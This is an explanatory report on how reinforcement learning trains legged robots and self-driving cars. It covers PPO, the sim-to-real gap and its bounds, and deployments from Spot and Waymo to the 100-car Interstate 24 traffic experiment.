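# Reinforcement learning in self-driving vehicles and legged robots: where it is used and what limits its transfer to the real world

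## What is reinforcement learning, and why is a controller trained in simulation?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, a rule written by engineers scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that it scores higher over time. RL has become the usual way to teach legged robots to walk, and developers of self-driving vehicles use it for a growing part of their training. In both fields, almost all of the trial and error happens in a simulator. The trained controller then has to work on a real machine, on ground or in traffic that the simulator reproduces only roughly, and many of the method's difficulties come from that step.

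### The basic terms

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, set out the standard vocabulary. The *state* is the full condition of the machine and its surroundings at one moment, including things no sensor measures, such as the friction under each foot. The *observation* is the part that the sensors deliver. An *action* is a command to the machine, and a *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The *reward* is a number that arrives after each action and stands for how good the result was. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Adding up the discounted rewards and averaging over everything that chance can change gives the *expected return*:

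J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Training searches for the policy with the highest J. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk over slopes, stairs and obstacles. The policy runs 50 times a second. Its inputs are the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, the joint positions and speeds, its own previous action and 108 measurements of the height of the nearby ground. Its output is a target position for each joint. The reward has nine terms, the largest of which add points for moving and turning at the commanded speed. Others subtract points for high joint torques, jerky commands and knocks to the knees or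 shanks. The discount factor is 0.99, so at 50 steps a second, rewards within the next few seconds matter most.

Driving has the same structure. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi gave their policy a bird's-eye picture of the road map and the recent movements of the car and surrounding traffic. The action can be a steering and throttle setting or a path for the next few seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual reward terms as collisions, leaving the road, time left before a possible collision, progress and smoothness. Engineers have to choose how much weight to give each.

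### How trials improve a policy

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's network directly, using the results of trials to estimate which changes will raise the return. The best-known example in robotics is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO repeats four steps.

1. Many copies of the current policy run in the simulator. During training the policy produces a range of likely actions, typically a bell curve around a preferred value, and draws one at random, so it keeps trying small variations.
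2. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. The algorithm compares what followed each action with that estimate. The difference is the action's *advantage*, which is positive if things went better than expected.
3. The algorithm changes the policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so.
4. It throws the old trials away and collects new ones with the changed policy.

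Step 3 causes most of the difficulty. A batch of trials is reasonably reliable only for judging policies close to the one that produced it, and a large change can ruin a policy that was working. PPO therefore calculates the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and it gives no further credit once that ratio leaves a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. If an action worked well, PPO gives credit for making it up to 20% more probable in one round, but not for increasing its probability further. This limit applies only to apparent improvements, so if a change makes the estimated result worse, PPO counts the full decline.

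Schulman and colleagues tested how much this limit helps on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that an untrained random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with the 0.8 to 1.2 band averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, worse than no training, though only because of a very low score on one task. Other ways of limiting the change scored between 0.62 and 0.74, so having some limit seems to matter more than which kind is used.

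These steps don't require equations for how the robot moves. The algorithm only has to run trials and score them, but it needs a great many. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once and ran each for 24 time steps per policy update, which gave 98,304 samples per update. After 1,500 updates, which took under 20 minutes on a single workstation, they had a policy that walked on the real robot. One physical ANYmal would have needed about 34 days of continuous walking and falling to collect the same number of samples.

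### Two alternatives: copying an expert and planning with a model

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, such as those of a human driver. It needs no reward function, and fleets of ordinary cars can record large amounts of driving. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to predict what the expert did at each recorded moment.

This is *open-loop* training, in which the recording continues unchanged whatever the network predicts. On the road, the policy runs in *closed loop*, where its actions change what it observes next. If it steers slightly too far left, the car enters a position that few careful human drivers recorded, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. Yang and colleagues describe how such small deviations can build up until the vehicle leaves the road.

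Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much cost these mistakes can add. Suppose a policy chooses wrongly with probability e per step in the situations the expert encounters, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the extra cost over T steps would be at most eT. In closed loop, where they do, it can reach eT². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 10 instead of 0.1.

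*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a policy that makes one mistake and is then lost for all the remaining steps, so an early mistake ruins nearly the whole run. With the same numbers, the average loss is about 4.9, which is half the theoretical maximum and almost fifty times 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger to address this problem. The learned policy acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the policy is trained again with these answers added to the data. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the total error then grows in proportion to T. However, an expert must be available to label all those situations.

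Researchers still disagree about how much the quadratic result matters in practice. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain copying can also keep error growth linear, given a suitable training loss, a consistent expert and a network that can represent the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, objected that such guarantees require matching the expert more exactly than is possible when actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles and joint positions. They proved that the errors of a simple, smooth copy can then grow exponentially with T, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. But they built their example to be hard, and Foster and colleagues saw no error growth when they copied a simulated two-legged walker with continuous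 commands. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid the exponential growth, including predicting several actions at a time and collecting more varied demonstrations. The eT² figure is best treated as a worst case that may not occur but that a developer has to rule out.

RL addresses the cause of the problem because the policy trains on the situations that its own actions produce, including those caused by its mistakes. But it needs a reward function and a safe place to make those mistakes. Driving developers often use imitation first and then RL.

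Model predictive control (MPC), in its basic form, uses an explicit physical model of the machine and involves no learning. Many times a second, the controller searches for the sequence of commands with the best predicted motion over a short horizon, carries out the beginning of that sequence, takes new measurements and searches again. MPC does its heavy computing while the machine moves, whereas RL does it beforehand and leaves only a quick pass through a neural network. Engineers can write limits on force or position into an MPC problem more easily than into a neural network, but the MPC model has to be simple enough to optimize in real time, while an RL simulator only has to run. The two approaches can also be combined, as in the Waabi system, which samples about 10,000 feasible paths, scores them with a learned network and follows the start of the best one before choosing again.

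### Why the trials take place in a simulator

The 34 days of robot time would be reason enough for most laboratories to train in simulation, and they cover only one training run. Engineers usually need many runs to get the reward and the settings right. Extensive trial and error can also damage a legged robot, as Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) warned in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

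The main objection to training cars on real roads is the danger to other people. Zhang and colleagues point out that a driving policy must practise safety-critical situations to handle them, and that creating those situations on a public road would be unethical. Updating the software during a drive without checking each new version is also dangerous. Rare events may take years to occur naturally, while a simulator can produce a thousand variations of a bad merge in an afternoon.

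A legged robot can learn to walk by training on the real machine. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur this way. The blog Interconnects, in *Pretraining quadrupeds*, describes a 2022 project in which a robot learned to walk in 20 minutes without a simulator, after the researchers had restricted it to a carefully chosen range of actions. These remain exceptions, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a car among pedestrians.

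The drawback of training in simulation is the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues call this loss the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the differences between the simulator and the real world. The distinction is useful because no simulator is exact, yet a policy can still transfer well if it tolerates the differences. Engineers try to make policies tolerant by varying the simulator's properties during training (domain randomization), and they reduce the differences by measuring the real machine and setting the simulator to match (system identification).

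Training can make simulator errors more harmful than they first appear, because RL tends to find faults in the simulated physics that offer an easy way to earn reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a simulator that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial event, which a policy then learns to bring about repeatedly.

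### How much can a small simulator error cost?

A standard result called the simulation lemma puts a limit on the damage. It compares one fixed policy in two worlds that have the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor. All rewards lie between 0 and R. The worlds differ only in what happens next: for every state and action, the simulator's probabilities for the next state are within a distance d of the true ones. The distance here is L1, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states, so d = 0.02 means that the simulator puts at most 1% of the probability in the wrong place. Under these assumptions, which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states in a slightly more general form, the policy's returns in the two worlds differ by at most

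γdR / (2(1 − γ)²)

The factor 1 − γ appears twice because errors accumulate over many steps and each error can also eliminate all the reward still to come. If γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the highest possible return is 100. The limit is then about 5 when d = 0.001 and about 99 when d = 0.02, so at the larger value it rules out almost nothing.

The formula is too pessimistic for larger errors because it counts the same misplaced probability more than once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the exact worst case, which is about 4.7 for d = 0.001 and about 50 for d = 0.02. In a walking example based on their proof, a simulated robot walks forever and earns 1 at every step, while the real one has a 1% chance per step of falling and never getting up. At 50 steps a second, the real robot lasts two seconds on average, and its return is about half the simulated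 one. Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the limit for a single policy.

Still, nobody can use the lemma to certify a walking robot. It assumes the policy has access to the true state, so it leaves out errors in simulated cameras and other sensors. Also, if the simulator predicts one exact spot for a foot and the foot lands a millimetre away, the L1 distance takes its maximum value of 2, even though the robot may walk on undisturbed. For continuous motion, Dann and colleagues often prefer measures that account for how far apart the two outcomes are. The lemma does show that small errors at each step can add up to a large loss, but engineers have to test on hardware to find out whether they do.

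### Where the policy sits, and who is responsible

A moving machine usually has several layers of control, each of which passes instructions to the one below.

| Layer | Car | Legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Which roads to take | Which way to cross a site |
| Motion plan | Path and speed for the next few seconds | Walking speed and heading, sometimes footholds |
| Command | Steering, throttle and brake | Target position for each joint |
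| Actuation | Motors and brakes carry out the command | Motors apply torque to reach the target |

A learned policy can replace one layer or several. The ANYmal policy takes a speed and heading from the layer above and outputs joint targets. A simple controller below it sets each motor's torque based on the joint's speed and distance from its target. Rudin and colleagues sent the joint targets to the motors without further filtering or checks. In driving, Zhang and colleagues note that most RL policies had worked at the command layer. They argue for moving up to the motion-planning layer, where a policy has to consider several seconds at once.

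A product that "uses reinforcement learning" may therefore use it in one of several ways, and the risks differ a good deal between them. The developer may have used RL for one stage in training a system that otherwise copies human drivers. A learned policy may control the machine directly, as in the ANYmal experiments, or it may only propose actions that other software checks and can overrule.

Driving systems for cars are also classified by what the human must do. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard scheme, has six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels depend on the roles engineers designed for the human and the system, not on what either actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. At Level 2, called *driver assistance* here, the system handles both steering and speed, but NHTSA, the US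 road safety regulator, holds the driver fully responsible for driving. At Level 4, called *driverless operation* here, the system drives only within limited service areas, where NHTSA says it needs no human driver. The level applies to the feature in use, and one car can offer features at different levels. The same policy could in principle run at either level, but at Level 4 nobody in the car has the Level 2 driver's job of noticing and correcting its mistakes.

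## Where is reinforcement learning in use today, on legs and on roads?

Most public information about RL in commercial robots and cars comes from the companies that make them. These companies tend to explain how they train their systems, but not how much of the finished behaviour comes from RL. Their fleet figures can also mislead, because many of the machines counted may run older software or software trained in other ways. For several important systems, though, it is possible to work out what the learned policy decides and what other software lies between it and the motors.

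### Spot combines a learned policy with MPC

Spot is a four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells for jobs such as inspecting factories and walking through nuclear plants during decommissioning. For years, MPC alone controlled its walking. According to Boston Dynamics, the right pattern of steps depends on the situation. On stairs, Spot needs to place its feet carefully, away from the edges, while after a slip it needs to take a very fast recovery step. Its software therefore ran dozens of MPC controllers at once, each with a different plan of steps. A scoring function compared their predicted results in less than a millisecond, and the controller with the highest score moved the robot.

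Robots with this software walked for hundreds of hours on average between falls. But running so many controllers used a lot of the onboard computer's capacity, which took time and energy. The scoring function was also hard to improve, because a change that prevented one kind of fall could make the robot perform worse in other situations.

In version 4.0 of Spot's software, released in 2024, a learned policy took over the choice that had required dozens of copies of the MPC controller to run in parallel. The policy doesn't command the motors directly, because MPC still moves the robot. The engineers kept MPC because it worked well, and used RL for the part they found hard to write by hand.

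Boston Dynamics trained the policy in more than a million simulations, with random stair sizes, ground roughness and friction. It rewarded the policy for following navigation commands without falling or bumping the robot's body into things. After testing the policy in simulation and on its own robots, the company sent it to customers in an ordinary software update.

The company says that Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery or irregular ground, but it gives no updated figure for the time between falls. At the time of the announcement, Spot robots had walked more than 250,000 km, mostly with the older controller, and were adding almost 40,000 km every three months.

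The combined design also keeps some of MPC's weaknesses. If the physical model is inaccurate for a situation, the learned policy can only partly compensate, because the model still governs the motion. Boston Dynamics has therefore been testing other designs. One combines a learned policy with a model-based controller that doesn't assume a regular, repeating gait, and with it the robot can climb boxes more than 70 cm high.

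It is less clear how the walking software has changed since then. Version 5.0 came out in May 2025 and version 5.1 in January 2026. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update* (2026) lists changes in 5.1 to inspection, cameras and security patrols, but none to walking. In a review of 2025, Boston Dynamics credits RL with "everyday reliability improvements for Spot" as well as acrobatics. That suggests Spot still uses RL, though the company doesn't say there whether MPC's role has changed.

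Researchers have also removed MPC altogether. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes its control policy as the first fully learned one on Spot hardware. With RL policies from the RAI Institute, a research organisation that works with Boston Dynamics, Spot ran at 5.2 metres per second, over three times its standard maximum speed. Customers don't get this kind of control by default. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*, the software interface for commanding individual joints is experimental and requires a special licence. These runs are therefore weak evidence of how Spot walks in a customer's factory.

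### Digit's "motor cortex"

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot with arms for picking up and carrying things. *Agility Robotics explains how to train a whole-body control foundation model* (The Robot Report, 2025), a reprint of the company's own account, describes a learned controller that Agility calls a motor cortex, after the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. The controller is a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. It has fewer than a million parameters, compared with billions in large language models.

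Agility trained the network entirely in simulation, fitting decades of simulated time into three or four days. Even 20 years in four days would be about 1,800 times faster than real time. The network then ran on the real robot with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

The motor cortex receives targets for the position and orientation of the hands and torso, and must move the whole body to reach them without falling. This is harder for Digit than for a robot arm bolted to the floor. Engineers design many humanoid controllers on the simplifying assumption that the feet stay planted while the hands work. Agility wanted Digit to step whenever that would help it reach something or keep its balance, and with RL, engineers could allow this without writing separate equations for every pattern of foot contact.

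Two training choices made the network more useful for warehouse-type work. First, Agility drew hand targets at random from the entire space that Digit should be able to reach, and rewarded the robot according to how close its hands came to them. Many research teams instead train humanoids on recordings of human movement, but people in those recordings seldom reach for the edges of their workspace. Second, Agility trained Digit to go to a place and stay there, so it should walk back by itself if somebody pushes it. Most policies for legged robots follow a commanded speed, which is easier to learn, but a person or another program must then keep correcting the robot as it drifts.

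Other software determines what the robot should do. In a March 2025 demonstration, an object detector found groceries, a conventional program worked through the steps of the task, and the motor cortex carried out the movements. Agility has also connected it to a version of Google's Gemini model.

Agility calls its motor cortex network an "always on" safety layer, meaning that it keeps the robot balanced whatever task is running. Unlike a runtime monitor, which checks another controller's commands, the motor cortex is itself the controller and could make mistakes. Agility also says the network is part of its effort to build and deploy working humanoids, but the uses it describes are demonstrations, which don't establish that the network runs on the Digit robots at customers' sites.

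### Atlas has large orders and little factory experience

Boston Dynamics also makes Atlas, a humanoid robot. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, reports that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to use about 25,000 Atlas robots in Hyundai and Kia car factories around the world over the next few years. Hyundai's robot training centre in Georgia began pilot operations in June 2026 and was in full operation by September.

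The 25,000 Boston Dynamics Atlas robots that Hyundai plans to deploy should not count as evidence of current use. According to 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), a Chinese news report, the first will start work in 2028, sorting parts into the order in which the assembly line needs them. Hyundai hopes to extend the work to assembling parts by 2030, and it plans a US plant that can build 30,000 robots a year. In November 2026, The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported that an Atlas was going to a semiconductor factory for the first time, for real-world testing.

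Atlas moves partly through RL. Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute began a joint RL project for the robot in early 2025, partly to improve transfer from simulation. For one set of movements, the RAI Institute adapted recordings of human motion to Atlas's body and trained a policy to reproduce them in about 150 million simulator runs. The policy worked on the real robot without further training. Boston Dynamics also describes a learned policy for handling a fridge in Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot*. The robot relies on sensing its own body, and it adapts to the fridge's weight, the grip of its feet and how the load settles against its arms and torso.

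The factory skills may depend more on imitation learning than on RL. Trainers at the Georgia centre operate the robots by remote control, 凤凰网 reports. Developers commonly use such sessions to record demonstrations for a policy to copy. If that is the purpose here, a finished Atlas could use RL for balance and whole-body movement and imitation learning for factory tasks, but the published accounts don't specify which method is used for what.

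### Waymo uses RL to train its driver

Waymo, which runs Level 4 driverless taxis, is the clearest example of a company using RL to train a driverless system, although it describes the method only in general terms.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes an AI system with three parts. The *driver* uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to produce a path for the car. The *simulator* creates traffic scenes in which other road users react to what the car does. The *critic* evaluates the driving. Waymo builds all three by adapting the same large model.

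Waymo uses RL in what it calls the inner loop, which relies on the simulator and the critic. The outer loop starts with recordings from cars on the road. The critic picks out poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data. The company then tests the revised driver in the simulator before deciding whether to release it. From Waymo's description, the outer loop sounds closer to imitation learning, except that the driver learns from corrected versions of its own behaviour as well as from human driving.

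Waymo's large "teacher" models are too slow to run in a car, so the company trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the teachers' behavior, and a student drives the car. A separate onboard validation layer checks each path the student proposes. Waymo doesn't specify whether it applies RL to the teacher, the student or both, or how much RL improves the driving.

By August 2026 the cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Their driving system includes RL, but RL's contribution can't be determined from the mileage, because the miles come from many versions of the software, and the sensors, detailed maps, imitation data and onboard checks also affect the results. Waymo does say that closed-loop simulation was essential for using RL.

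### Driver assistance: large fleets and less detail

The Chinese company Momenta, which supplies driving software to car makers, features RL more prominently in its marketing than Waymo does. Momenta sells its software for private cars as assisted driving, so a human has to supervise it.

In March 2026, Momenta (2026) called its R6 system the first RL model in China to reach mass production on an end-to-end architecture, in which one trained system turns sensor data into driving decisions. It said R6 would go into FAW Toyota cars that year, including the electric bZ5. The company reported selecting more than 100 million high-value training samples from over 8 billion km of driving.

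R7 followed in April. According to Momenta (2026), engineers first train a world model, a network that predicts how a traffic scene will develop, on large amounts of recorded driving. They then use it as a closed-loop simulator, where the driving policy practises with RL through what the company describes as tens of millions of imagined sequences. This is meant to give the policy experience of rare events, which Momenta says it aims to handle better than human drivers. At the launch it showed clips such as a car reacting to a falling apple. Clips chosen by a company can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

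Momenta also reported that more than 800,000 production vehicles carried its systems, up from nearly 300,000 a year earlier. That total covers all its products. When Momenta announced it, R7 was only entering mass production and R6 had not yet reached the FAW Toyota models, so most of these vehicles may run other software. Momenta does not say how many run software it trained with RL, or which other programs check or limit the model's output in the car.

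The start-up comma.ai has published much more about a much smaller system, its openpilot software, which adds driver assistance to many existing car models. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that steers from camera images. They trained it in closed loop and compared two simulators built from real recordings. One shifts recorded images to show the road from a slightly different position, and the other is a world model that generates new images.

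By the definition in the previous section, this is closed-loop imitation learning, though it resembles RL. The policy is trained to copy a second model, not to maximize reward. At each moment, the second model is given images from a few seconds in the future and computes how to get back to where the human driver ended up. The method is much like DAgger, with a neural network in place of the human expert.

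The experiment still helps explain why developers want closed-loop training. A policy trained only on recordings predicted human paths slightly more accurately than two policies trained in closed loop. But when it had to steer in a separate simulator, it settled into a good lane position in only 5 of 24 tests and completed 8 of 20 lane changes. Both closed-loop policies passed all 24 lane tests; one completed all 20 lane changes and the other completed 19. Goff and colleagues then put these two policies on the road with 500 users for about two months. Conventional cruise control handled the speed, and the human driver remained responsible. Drivers made more than 87,000 trips and had the system on for about half the distance, which shows that they found it useful but is little evidence of its safety.

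### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The most detailed public account of RL-trained controllers in ordinary traffic comes from a research experiment. In November 2022, CIRCLES, a group of universities and car makers, sent about 100 cars onto Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, during the morning rush hour to test whether a few carefully controlled cars could smooth traffic for everyone.

#### The idea

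Dense traffic can stop and start for no visible reason. One driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels back along the road. This braking and accelerating wastes fuel. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow gently when the traffic ahead brakes, so the cars behind it have less to react to.

Earlier work suggested that very few such cars might be enough to reduce stop-and-go waves. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 21 people drove around a circular track and these waves formed. When one car switched to a hand-written controller, the variation in speed fell by 50% to 80% and fuel consumption by 20% to 40%. Reducing the waves on a motorway is much harder, because it has several lanes and drivers can move into any gap that a controlled car leaves.

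#### What the policy controlled

The RL policy ran on Nissan Rogue cars and set only the maximum speed and the following gap (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds) on their existing adaptive cruise control. Nissan's system then determined the acceleration and kept its normal safety functions, and a trained driver sat at the wheel.

The team had first worked on policies that commanded acceleration directly. Switching to the cruise control gave the policy less influence over the car but allowed nearly 100 vehicles to take part instead of a few. The policy received the car's own speed and recent movements, the current cruise control settings and whether another vehicle was within about 80 metres, but not the distance to the car in front. It also received a target speed from a central server, which estimated conditions further along the road. The server's traffic data were about three minutes old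 and averaged over stretches of 500 to 800 metres.

#### Training and the reward

Jang and colleagues trained the policy with PPO in a simple simulator with a single lane. The first car in the line replayed a speed recording from the real Interstate 24. Behind it came the controlled car and 24 simulated human drivers, whose behaviour the team had set so that small disturbances would grow into waves. The final reward at each time step was

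r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃E − c₄G

Here *a* is the controlled car's acceleration, *v* its speed and *v\** the server's target speed. *E* is the average fuel consumption of the controlled car and the cars behind it. *G* equals 1 if the gap in front is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ weight the terms.

The final design took five versions. The reward in the first consisted only of penalties for the car's own fuel use and for acceleration. Simulated cars learned to crash, because a crash ended the run and prevented further penalties. The second version added a point for every time step and a penalty for unsuitable gaps, but the crashes continued and most of the policies made fuel economy worse. The crashes stopped in the third version, which counted the fuel use of the whole line of cars and made the policy look further ahead. The policy then kept the largest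 gap the rules allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty for distance. The fifth version switched from acceleration to the cruise-control settings.

The policy that worked best in congestion slowed free-flowing simulated traffic by 28% to 34%, so the team used it below 60 mph and a second policy above that speed. In a simulation of congested traffic where 4% of the cars used the combined controller, fuel economy improved by about 9%.

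#### The week on the road

Tests in real traffic revealed faults largely unrelated to the policy's training. On Monday, when five cars tested the RL controller, one car's speed setting went to 59 mph while the car was stopped. The team added a limit that kept the setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second, and always between 20 and 73 mph, so a stationary car would get a setting of 20 mph.

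The controller was also meant to work only in the westbound direction, where the morning congestion was. It determined direction from whether the GPS latitude was rising, but in standing traffic, small GPS errors could make a westbound car appear to be going the other way. The team eventually compared each car's position with a map of the road and determined its direction by a vote over the last ten readings.

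| Day in November 2022 | Main fleet | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | More than 80 Nissans on standard cruise control | Faults in the five cars testing RL |
| Tuesday 15 | None, because of bad weather | None reported in the eight cars testing RL |
| Wednesday 16 | More than 80 Nissans with RL | Server offline for about 10 minutes; some cars misjudged direction |
| Thursday 17 | More than 80 Nissans with RL | Server slow or not responding |
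| Friday 18 | 100 Nissans with RL | None reported |

*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the operation around the cars involved more than 60 researchers, as well as Nissan, General Motors and Toyota. Of the 702 people who volunteered to drive, 170 completed the training. The drivers followed two fixed routes, each about seven miles one way, while 276 roadside cameras recorded all the traffic on a 4.2-mile stretch.

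Some of the 100 cars may not have used RL. Jang and colleagues list 100 Nissans with the RL controller on Friday, but they also mention a group of Toyotas with a different controller. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes 100 vehicles in total, running "various control algorithms". It seems safest to treat 100 as the maximum number of cars under RL control.

#### Did the traffic become smoother?

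The researchers couldn't observe the same morning without the controlled cars, and traffic varied too much from day to day for a simple comparison. Tuesday was the only morning without a controlled fleet, and bad weather made it unsuitable for comparison. So they compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car, using recordings from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday.

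As Jang and colleagues had hoped, vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less in speed and used less fuel on average than vehicles further back. They also calculated a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration for slower traffic on Friday. It was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car, 29% lower than the 14.40 for those between 300 and 600 metres behind.

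These findings are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would provide. The vehicles close behind the controlled cars were also moving more slowly, which the researchers attribute to the controlled cars opening up gaps. The fuel figures are a model's estimates of consumption at each moment, based on speeds in the video. A slower car generally burns less fuel per second even if it burns no less per mile, so part of the apparent saving could come from lower speed. The parts of the road with many controlled cars may also have differed in other ways. The data include Thursday, when the policy often lacked the server information it had trained with.

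Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that further analysis could change them. *CIRCLES*, a summary by Vanderbilt University, one of the partners, states more confidently that the experiment demonstrated smoother traffic and lower fuel consumption for all vehicles when controlled cars made up about 5% of the traffic. The published comparison is stronger evidence for the smoothing than for the fuel saving, and it doesn't prove that either extended to all vehicles. The week's experiment established that dozens of cars could run an RL policy in live traffic, within tight limits and with a person at the wheel.

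### How close the policy is to the motors

The table compares the systems by what the learned part decides and what other components surround it. It includes openpilot, whose policy learned without a reward, for comparison.

| System | What the learned part decides | Other software | Who supervises | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot since 4.0 | The choice that once required dozens of MPC controllers | MPC moves the robot | Customer's operators, often from a distance | 250,000 km walked, mostly before 4.0 | Boston Dynamics |
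| Digit's motor cortex | Whole-body movement towards set targets | Object detection and task planning | Agility, in demonstrations | Customer use not established | The Robot Report |
| Atlas | Whole-body movement in demonstrations | Not public for factory work | Trainers | 25,000 planned; first deployment due in 2028 | Lee; 凤凰网 |
| Waymo | The car's path | Separate check of each path | No human driver | Over 200 million driverless miles | Waymo |
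| Momenta R6 and R7 | Driving decisions | Not public | The driver | Part of a fleet of over 800,000 | Momenta |
| openpilot | Steering | Conventional cruise control | The driver | 500 users in the study | Goff and colleagues |
| Interstate 24 | Cruise-control speed and gap | Speed limits; Nissan's cruise control | A trained driver | Up to 100 cars | Jang and colleagues |

Learned policies usually control the motors more directly in legged robots than in cars. The research policies for ANYmal and Spot command the joints directly, and Digit's motor cortex controls the whole body, with no separate planner for foot placement. Spot's commercial software is an important exception. At Waymo, RL helps train a planner, and other software checks the planner's path before the car follows it. On Interstate 24, the policy could adjust only two settings, both of which drivers can change with a button.

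One likely reason is that a car that swerves can kill somebody, while a robot that falls in an empty corridor mostly damages itself. A path is also easier to check than a joint command. Software can compare a car's path over the next few seconds with the positions of nearby vehicles and reject it if it leads to a collision. A single target angle for a robot's knee is harder to judge, because whether it is good depends on how the other joints move and on what the policy does a fraction of a second later.

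## How is a legged robot trained to walk?

Most learned walking policies send target angles to a robot's joints and are trained in broadly the same way. Thousands of simulated robots try to follow random walking commands on terrain that gets more difficult as the policy improves. Rudin and colleagues' policy for the four-legged ANYmal is a good example because they published its reward weights and most of their other settings.

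### One training run, step by step

Each simulated ANYmal starts in the middle of an 8-metre square of terrain with a random direction and speed to follow. The attempt ends after 20 seconds, or earlier if the robot's body hits the ground. Every 20 milliseconds, the policy takes in the command and new sensor readings and sets a target angle for each of the 12 joints.

The motors need instructions more often than that. Between policy steps, a proportional-derivative (PD) controller keeps recalculating the torque at each joint:

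torque = K₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − K₂ × joint speed

K₁ acts like the stiffness of a spring and K₂ like a damper. The joint doesn't have to reach its target. A target below the ground, for example, makes the leg press down harder. Rudin and colleagues recalculated the torques 200 times a second in simulation, four times for every policy step. Real robots similarly run some processes faster than others. In *UniCon*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a control loop on the Unitree H1 humanoid 50 times a second, while the robot's own software refreshed the sensor readings about 500 times a second.

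After each step, the simulator adds up the nine reward terms:

| What the term measures | Form | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error in forward and sideways speed | exp(−error²/0.25) | 1 |
| Error in turning speed | exp(−error²/0.25) | 0.5 |
| Time each foot spends in the air | seconds above or below 0.5 | 2 |
| Up-and-down speed of the body | −speed² | 4 |
| Rolling and pitching of the body | −speed² | 0.05 |
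| Changes in the joint targets | −rate² | 0.25 |
| Joint speeds and accelerations | −(sum of squares) | 0.001 |
| Joint torques | −(sum of squares) | 0.00002 |
| Collisions of knees, shanks or feet | −number | 0.001 |

The weights are hard to compare directly because the terms have different units. Although the torque weight is very small, the penalty is about 0.38 if all 12 joints exert 40 newton-metres. A robot that misses its commanded speed by 0.1 metres per second still gets 96% of the points for speed, while one that misses by 0.5 gets 37%. Bouncing up and down at 0.5 metres per second subtracts a full point, which is as much as perfect speed tracking adds.

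No reward term prescribes a gait. Training always produced a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, but the robot often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low. The engineers adjusted the reward weights by trial and error until the motion suited the real robot.

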